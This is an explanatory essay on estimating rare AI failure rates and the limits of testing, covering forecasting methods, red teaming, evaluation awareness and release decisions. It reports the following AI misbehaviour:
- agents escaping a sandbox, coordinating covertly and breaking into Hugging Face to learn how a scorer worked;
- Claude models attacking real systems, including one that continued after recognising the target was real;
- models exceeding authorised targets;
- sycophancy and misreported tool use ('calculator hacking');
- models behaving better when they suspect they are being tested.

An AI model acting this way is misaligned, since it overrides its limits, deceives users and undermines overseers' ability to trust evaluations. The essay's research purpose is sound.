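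Fixing the faults found during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time was almost 12 times as long by the 130th failure as by the 40th, but the estimated time to the next failure had grown by a factor of less than four. They also cite a study of some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

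A repair can also introduce a new fault, which weakens the evidence from earlier tests. This problem is probably worse for language models because developers often repair them with further training. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves outside that task.

Cheaper computing has made it more practical to run large numbers of tests. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their earlier paper and noted that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing. They thought this made other doubts more important, such as whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the judgement of each result. Similarly, a company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once but still has to decide which answers were failures.

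Engineers have always had evidence besides testing. Suppose an analyst thinks a program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in a million uses. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the probability that it is perfect rises from 50% to only 50.2%, because a flawed program would also pass them all 99% of the time. An analyst who was 99% sure at the start would still be about 99% sure. Nearly all the confidence comes from what the analyst knew before testing, so Littlewood and Strigini asked whether knowledge of the design could justify a strong starting belief.

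In older kinds of engineering, a system's design can often give confidence that testing alone can't. An engineer can build a bridge to carry several times its expected load, keep the design simple, or change only one part of a design that has worked for decades. Littlewood and Strigini found that software offers weaker versions of these assurances. Software has no obvious equivalent of load, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of anything. A company's past success is also limited evidence. If its method has produced ten good programs out of ten, an observer who started with no opinion about the method should give the next program only an 11 in 12 chance of being good. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the system, which may leave out something important about the real world.

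Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even all this evidence together would fall well short of the most demanding requirements. They recommended keeping safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts that engineers can analyse, and requiring less of complex software. For instance, British nuclear guidelines did not let analysts assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the evidence. *Design for validation* similarly recommends designing systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that engineers cannot measure accurately.

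Developers have even less of this knowledge about a trained network. They did not divide it into parts with stated jobs, and there is usually no exact specification that it could be proved to meet. A new model may also differ from its predecessor in far more than one component. Interpretability could eventually justify stronger starting beliefs, but for now AI developers have to rely on testing more than aircraft engineers did, and they understand their systems less well.

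In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini said that the reliability an engineer can show depends on the system and the available evidence. They objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit for every system, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. A chatbot that recommends films may need only a few thousand tests.

### Do different systems fail together?

Engineers had hoped to avoid the testing problem by combining several versions of a program. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, and the system takes a majority vote, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. Engineers could then test each version to an achievable standard and calculate the failure rate of the combined system.

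John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million test inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance, although on average a version failed on only 7 in 10,000 inputs.

Some inputs are harder than others, which would produce this pattern even if the programmers never met. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on 7% of those, independently, and on no others. Each program then fails on 7 in 10,000 inputs overall. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on the same input about once in 2 million. Because all their failures fall among the hard inputs, both fail about once in 20,000.

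Developers can use one company's model to check another's. Unlike identical copies, the two models won't share every flaw, but they may do badly on the same requests. Developers have to test the models together to learn how often both fail at once, and these joint failures may be too rare to show up in the tests.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only success or failure leaves out how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used that information to forecast failures that had not yet occurred.

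A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt the model usually refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. Some researchers call the chance of this the prompt's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt and counting the harmful ones. They can also compute the probability of one exact answer directly, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens, even if the result is far too small for the answer to show up in sampling.

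The method then looks at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for the highest scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

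This is a straight line, so the researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer prompts.

In the made-up example below, the developer measured the first two rows and extrapolated the rest. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent halves, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² and so on.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
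|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 3 |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 test prompts once, she would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer. Yet the line suggests that among a million prompts, one would produce a harmful answer about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a version of Claude without the usual safety training write 100,000 requests. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and the base versions of both.

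Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sizes and models, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they can make a model look safe when it isn't.

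Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful answer, which misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the team correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one request would succeed in more than half of attempts. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, although its answers may not match what it would do in practice.

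### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that these forecasts assume that the line stays straight all the way to the scale of deployment and that the test contains the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures.

Random sampling does not guarantee that the second assumption holds. If one request in 5,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a random test of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of containing none, while a million requests in real use would contain about 200. If the test contained none, its ten highest scores would give no information about the prompts that matter most.

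Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

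This contrasts with Jones's results, where overestimates were more common. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis suggests this may be because random noise in the highest scores tends to raise the forecast, while leaving out a kind of prompt lowers it. Jones's team used the same instruction to generate all its requests for a given substance, so they were probably more alike than the messages real people send. The team also never tested a forecast at the scale of billions of requests, because measuring the true answer would have cost too much.

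A newer study, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), has a similar limitation. It used extreme value theory on 7,725 prompts, made by rewording 309 harmful requests 25 times each. It tested a random 30% of the prompts and forecast the risk from the rest. With 25 versions of each request, almost every request would have appeared in both parts, so the experiment could not show what happens when the test misses a whole kind of request.

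To improve the forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned the model to make its worst failures follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where users tried to extract a password. In one early version, the forecasts improved but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%, so the model had become more predictable partly by becoming less safe. They fixed this by blocking training signals that would raise a risk score. They tried the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

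### Looking for failures on purpose

Developers also hire people, or use other models, to search for prompts that make a model fail. This practice, called red teaming, usually gives developers many more examples of failures to fix than random testing does, because the searchers try the most promising attacks and build on whatever works.

The share of attacks that succeed depends on the searchers' skill and choices as much as on the model, so it doesn't estimate how often the model will fail in use. If 50 out of 1,000 attacks work, a better search might raise that 5% success rate to 50% without any change to the model or its users. According to Jones and colleagues, searchers can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

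Researchers can estimate how often a failure would occur in use if they know how much more often they tested a prompt than users would send it. Suppose 1 real request in 10,000 is about explosives. Testers try 1,000 random requests about explosives, and the model fails on 30, or 3%. Such failures would then occur on about 0.03 × 0.0001, or 3 in a million, of all requests. Testers sampling from all requests would need about 10 million tests to find 30 of them. Statisticians call the general method importance sampling. In the study of reworded requests, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, according to the forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*.

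But the limit of 3 in a million covers only failures on requests about explosives. If the testers also try 10,000 requests on other subjects and see no failure, they can't exclude a rate of 3 in 10,000 there, which is 100 times higher. Importance sampling is efficient when people know roughly where the failures are, but it does little to lower the limit on failures that nobody has thought of.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour by searching for it in stages and recording how rare each stage is. Researchers start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, and make small changes to them to find new prompts whose responses are at least as extreme. Then they repeat the process. If they keep the top tenth at each of three stages, and a fifth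 of the final prompts produce responses past the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The team used this method to study extremely long and repetitive responses, and in some cases needed only 200 tests.

Eshra and colleagues estimated how likely a rare behaviour was on prompts that a mathematical procedure had assembled from tokens, not on requests from users. The estimates changed considerably when a different model generated the prompts. The team therefore presents the figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

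When failures are common enough to count, prompts closer to ordinary use seem to give better estimates of failure rates than difficult prompts do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared forecasts from simulated everyday use with forecasts from real prompts that testers had selected because they were challenging. The simulation gave the better estimate of the rate after release in six of nine categories of forbidden content. These included all four categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 since the previous model, but only two of the five where it had changed less. Eshra and colleagues note that such simulations also lose precision as failures become rarer, so a developer who uses one to estimate a one-in-a-billion risk still faces the 3/n limit.

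## Do laboratory observations hold in deployment?

Even an exact failure rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Researchers call it distribution shift when people use a model in situations that differ from those it was trained or tested in. This shift can have a large effect even though the model is the same.

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of common requests and 20% of unusual ones, and that unusual requests make up 1% of the tests but 20% of real use:

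| | Failures on common requests | Failures on unusual requests | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 99% × 0.1% = 0.1% | 1% × 20% = 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Real use | 80% × 0.1% = 0.08% | 20% × 20% = 4% | 4.1% |

Failures are nearly 14 times as common in use as in the tests. More tests of the same kind would only make the developer more certain that the failure rate in the tests is 0.3%.

A developer can correct for this by reweighting, which uses the same idea as importance sampling. She measures the failure rate for each kind of request and weights it by that kind's expected share of real use. In 10,000 tests, she would typically see about 10 failures among 9,900 common requests and 20 among 100 unusual ones. Weighting the two failure rates by the correct shares would give an overall rate of 4.1%. This estimate is rough, because 20 failures in 100 tests are consistent with a true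 failure rate of about 13% to 29% for unusual requests, and so with an overall rate of 2.7% to 5.9%.

Reweighting works only if she knows which kinds of request matter, how often the model fails on each, and how common each will be in use. If she never sorted her prompts by kind, she sees only 30 failures in 10,000 and has no reason to expect a higher rate in use. She also can't reweight a kind of request that her tests left out. If such requests make up 2% of real use and the model fails on half of them, they add one percentage point to the overall failure rate. Because of underspecification, two models with the same test score may fail on those requests at very different rates.

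Requests are only part of what changes when a model leaves the laboratory.

### Medical advice and the people who ask for it

A researcher who tests a model on a medical case usually gives it a complete description, but patients have to decide which symptoms to mention and how to act on the reply. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), the three language models in the study did well on their own, but people who used them were no better than a control group at choosing what to do next and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Participants and models often exchanged incomplete information, and participants had trouble using the models' suggestions.

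A strong model can give weak results in use. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient mentions the important symptoms 70% of the time, the model then gives the right advice 95% of the time, and the patient recognises and follows good advice 70% of the time. The whole process succeeds in 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 47%, of cases. A test of the model alone measures only the 95%, and a perfect model would raise the overall success rate only to 49%.

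Expertise doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not significantly improve 50 physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. Bean's participants also made decisions about imaginary illnesses. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or leave out something embarrassing.

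### An update that passed its checks

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o with real users but still missed that it made ChatGPT flatter people. This behaviour is called sycophancy, a tendency to please users at the expense of good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update was released despite the problem.

OpenAI had run its standard tests, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, in which a small number of ordinary users tried the new version. Those users made their own requests, so the prompts came from real use. But OpenAI judged the result by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and people seemed to like the new version. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI knew its expert testers were uneasy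 but launched the update because users had responded well.

Training had probably made those signals less trustworthy. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and also score better in such a test. OpenAI had also tested several of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that they may have made the model sycophantic only in combination.

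### Tests that reached real systems

When developers deploy a model, they give it a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, and often add filters and monitors that can block harmful actions. They may remove these protections in a test to find out what the model can do without them.

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident from OpenAI's offices (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from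 one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

These events give a poor estimate of what the same models would do inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a later test in which ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise computer infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A test with easier tasks might also have given far less sign of trouble. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

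Testing each agent separately could have misled OpenAI in the other direction. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents together reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group, a behaviour that nobody could have measured by testing only one agent.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the internet was available.

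The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, so the rate of six runs in 141,006 does not estimate how often customers would see it.

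OpenAI has since built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI released in September 2026, never did. OpenAI had expanded its training against this sort of behaviour, so the test may resemble Astra's training more closely than future unexpected situations will. The test could also miss rare failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. According to Forkast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra carried out attacks through the software supply chain in the institute's simulations.

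### When a model recognises a test

Mythos 5 wrongly treated the real world as a test. Developers usually worry about the opposite problem, evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test would look safer in the laboratory than it is.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real conversations. They gave models 1,000 records of both, from 61 sources, and asked them to identify the tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best result in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work.

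Li and colleagues ran a newer version with 12 models and 746 records. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large companies scored higher than its predecessors. If the ratings for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.89 means a model can identify about 81% of tests while wrongly flagging 19% of real conversations.

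Small choices of method affect these figures. Li and colleagues found that questions that brought out one model's awareness could work badly on another, so they chose up to five for each model. They also found that every model they tried rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings, although it has nothing to do with whether the conversation was a test, so they corrected for it.

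A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Researchers therefore also look for signs of recognition during ordinary tests, starting with the reasoning that many models write before answering. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. These rates come from different tests, so they don't show which model recognises tests more often.

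Written reasoning also misses a good deal. Anthropic looked for signs of suspicion in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found them in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), breaks the results down by individual turn:

| Signs that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
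|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written signs only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the text would have noticed suspicion in 1.1% of turns and missed it in another 6.5%. The internal method gave a clear signal in only 0.3 of the 1.1 percentage points where the model had openly written about a test, so it may have missed silent suspicion too. In later cards, Anthropic describes spoken awareness of being tested as significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, which it gives as one of its main alignment findings. It describes awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized".

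Whether models behave differently when they suspect a test matters for safety. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that training against covert misbehaviour had made it much rarer in tests. They also found evidence that models misbehaved less when they thought they were being tested, and could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. Anthropic examined the effect more directly by suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested. According to the system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation, which is that the model may spot misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users.

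Test results can be misleading if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 2% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 80% of tests but only 5% of real conversations, testers will measure a rate of about 0.5%, while the rate in use will be about 1.9%. To correct the estimate, testers would have to know when the model was suspicious, which is hard to measure. A model could also behave worse in tests if it concludes that nothing it does there has consequences.

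### When tests exaggerate a danger

Test results can make a model look more dangerous than it is in practice. Language models outperform experts on some written tests about laboratory biology, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people make a virus.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody gave them protocols or technical help. The main question was how many would complete three tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

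Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and materials for work with DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above the models.

Novices had gained much more from such help on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Those participants also had to ask the right questions and interpret the replies, so difficulty in using a chatbot probably does not explain the whole gap between written tests and the laboratory, where people also need practical skill.

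The models may have helped people in the laboratory trial, which had nine successes in total and could have missed a sizeable benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the study after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the group without them. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about later ones, which is one reason developers may take precautions before anyone has demonstrated a danger.

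### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more like real use by building them from past conversations. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write another. It then uses a model to grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and search them for new ones. After the release, it grades real conversations in the same way and compares the rates of misbehaviour with those in the test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

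Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that distinguish a test from real use. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed conversations, and almost 100% of traditional tests.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's researchers finalised forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares these with a naive forecast of no change from the previous model. Overall, the replay method was no better, as many rates had barely changed and a forecast of no change is hard to beat in those cases. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay method was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

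The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in actual use, any remaining error had to come from the test environment, such as web tools that behaved differently. This was the main cause of the largest errors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

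That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. But all the models belonged to one series and came out within about seven months. People may use a very different model in new ways, and their habits change even without such a model. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier.

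Replay also covers only one reply at a time. It improves on tidy medical cases by preserving the vague descriptions that real patients give, but it can't show whether those patients understand the advice or act on it. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Researchers also can't replay dangerous situations that have not yet come up in real use, so they still have to invent them, and a model may recognise that they are invented.

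Agents are harder to replay, because they act on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI had a model imitate the responses of the agents' tools, using 120,000 records of its own employees' work with coding agents. A second model was shown a real and a simulated record and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had the original files and a database of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

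Outside researchers usually can't get such data because the conversations are private. OpenAI therefore tried the method with WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so outsiders could still learn something useful about a company's model.

### Releasing to a few people first

A staged release gives a model to a small group before everyone else. Since the sycophancy episode, OpenAI has planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates. Anthropic's safety assessments include reports from pilot users and automatic monitoring of use inside the company.

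Early users respond to what the model writes and act on its advice, which replaying recorded conversations cannot show. But there are few early users, so rare failures may not appear. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a pilot of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of producing even one case. At 100 million conversations a day, the full release would produce about 100 cases daily. A staged release still limits the damage from common failures, because fewer people meet them before the company can respond.

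People who volunteer for early versions may also be more experienced or more forgiving than the public, and a two-week pilot cannot show the effects of months of emotional reliance on a chatbot. Above all, the company has to look for the right thing. The flattering model did well in OpenAI's A/B test, which was a small staged release.

### Watching after release

Monitoring after release is the only one of these methods that observes the finished product with its actual users. It worked fairly quickly for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day. OpenAI could act this quickly because many people noticed the fault and the model ran on its own computers. A developer who has published a model's weights can't withdraw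 the copies that others have downloaded.

Less obvious problems can last much longer. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April 2026, but the company only found them in late July, when it searched for them. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. At OpenAI, one team saw agents leaving messages and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. People who later led the response did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

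OpenAI had not turned on its monitors of written reasoning for those tests. It says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But its investigators had already used examples from the incident to improve the monitoring, so this is better evidence that the system would catch a repeat of the incident than something new. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

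Such monitors depend on models that reason in words people can follow. Forkast reports that Astra's internal reasoning has become more opaque, although monitors that look only at its actions work better than they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, who worked on OpenAI's replay study, have publicly said they are deeply concerned about the growing opacity. The study's method relies on written reasoning to detect some kinds of misbehaviour, including after release, when OpenAI checks whether its forecasts were right.

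## Deciding when a risk cannot be ruled out

Forecasts, inspections, tests and pilots all leave a developer with a range of possible failure rates. Eventually she has to release the model, hold it back, or gather more evidence. The right choice depends on how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do, and how much of her uncertainty she could remove before deciding.

### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

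Suppose two teams test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and both report finding no evidence that it could. The first team asked the finished assistant direct questions, which it refused to answer. It would probably have refused whether or not it had the knowledge, so suppose this test had a 5% chance of exposing a real danger. The second team used a version trained not to refuse, gave it tools, and worked with specialists for weeks, so suppose their test had a 95% chance of exposing a real danger.

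If the developer put the chance of the danger at 20% before testing, the first team's report lowers her estimate only to 19%, while the second team's lowers it to about 1%. The first report should barely affect her decision, but after the second she might reasonably release the model with ordinary safeguards, depending on how bad the harm would be.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of the first kind. A limited group of staff inside the company used a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on these failures, and then restored limited access. Good results on the old tests had been almost no evidence that these failures were absent.

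### What it is worth to know the failure rate

Suppose that releasing a model is worth 1, in some unit such as a million pounds, and that a failure would cost 2,000. The probability of a failure is either 0.00001 or 0.001, and the developer thinks these are equally likely. The average is 0.000505, so her expected result from a release is

1 − 2,000 × 0.000505 = −0.01

Holding the model back is worth 0, which is slightly better, so she refuses to release it.

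Now suppose a study could tell her which probability is true. If it is the lower one, she releases the model and expects 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. If it is the higher one, a release would bring 1 − 2 = −1, so she holds the model back and gets 0. Before she sees the result, her expected value is

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.49

The study raises the value of her decision from 0 to 0.49, almost half of what the release itself is worth. Decision theorists call this increase the value of information, and it is the most she should be willing to pay for the study. The study is valuable because one of its two possible results would change her mind, even though it does not make the model safer.

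Another developer knows that the probability is exactly 0.000505. She also expects −0.01 and refuses, but studying the model can't help her because all her uncertainty is aleatory. She doesn't know whether this release will be the one in about 2,000 that fails.

Real studies seldom give a definite answer. Suppose the first developer can rehearse the release 1,000 times, and each rehearsal fails at the true rate. The chance that all 1,000 succeed is 99% if the true rate is the lower one and 37% if it is the higher one. If they all succeed, the chance that she faces the higher rate falls from 50% to 27%, and releasing the model is worth 0.44. If any fail, she holds the model back. Averaged over both outcomes, the rehearsals are worth 0.30 to her. A clean run would change her decision even though it would not rule out the higher rate, since by the 3/n rule 1,000 clean tests exclude only failure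 rates above 3 in 1,000.

The equal odds were an assumption, and for a new model nobody may have good grounds for them. Let q be the probability that the higher failure rate is the true one. A release is then worth

0.98 × (1 − q) − q = 0.98 − 1.98q

which is positive if q is below about 49%. An adviser who puts q at 20% expects a gain of 0.58 from the release, and one who puts it at 80% expects a loss of 0.60. They can't both be satisfied. But both would pay about 0.20 for the study, the optimist because it might prevent a bad release and the pessimist because it might permit a good one. People who disagree badly about the odds can therefore agree on what to find out first.

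A developer who will not assign probabilities could choose the action with the least bad worst case. In this example, she would hold the model back. She would also hold back almost any other model, because she can always imagine a failure rate high enough to make the release a mistake.

### Safeguards before the answer

Developers usually have a further option, which is to release the model with extra protection. Suppose safeguards cost 0.1 and prevent nine failures in ten:

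| Choice | Lower failure rate | Higher failure rate | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release | 0.98 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Study first, then decide | 0.98 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Release with safeguards | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

With these figures, the safeguards are a better choice than the study. They also make the study less valuable, because the developer would now use it only to decide whether she could drop them. Both conclusions depend on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented only one failure in ten, a release would be back at −0.01.

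Anthropic chose safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protection for models that reach certain capability thresholds. Anthropic explained that the same requirement applies if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold.

Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger standard, called ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and in its report on the new protections Anthropic said that it "could not rule out the need" for them. It released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution, without having settled whether the model needed it. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next standard up, claiming evidence that the model did not pose that higher level of danger.

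The added protections were narrow and included classifiers, which are separate models that check prompts and replies as they appear and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to stop people stealing the weights. Some limited how fast data could leave its computers, which would slow a theft because the weights of a large model are a very large file. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computation and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

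OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two comparable levels, High and Critical. In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, OpenAI classed the system as High for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Later that year, Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI had begun to plan as though its new models could pose a High risk. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI classed the model as High for cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence.

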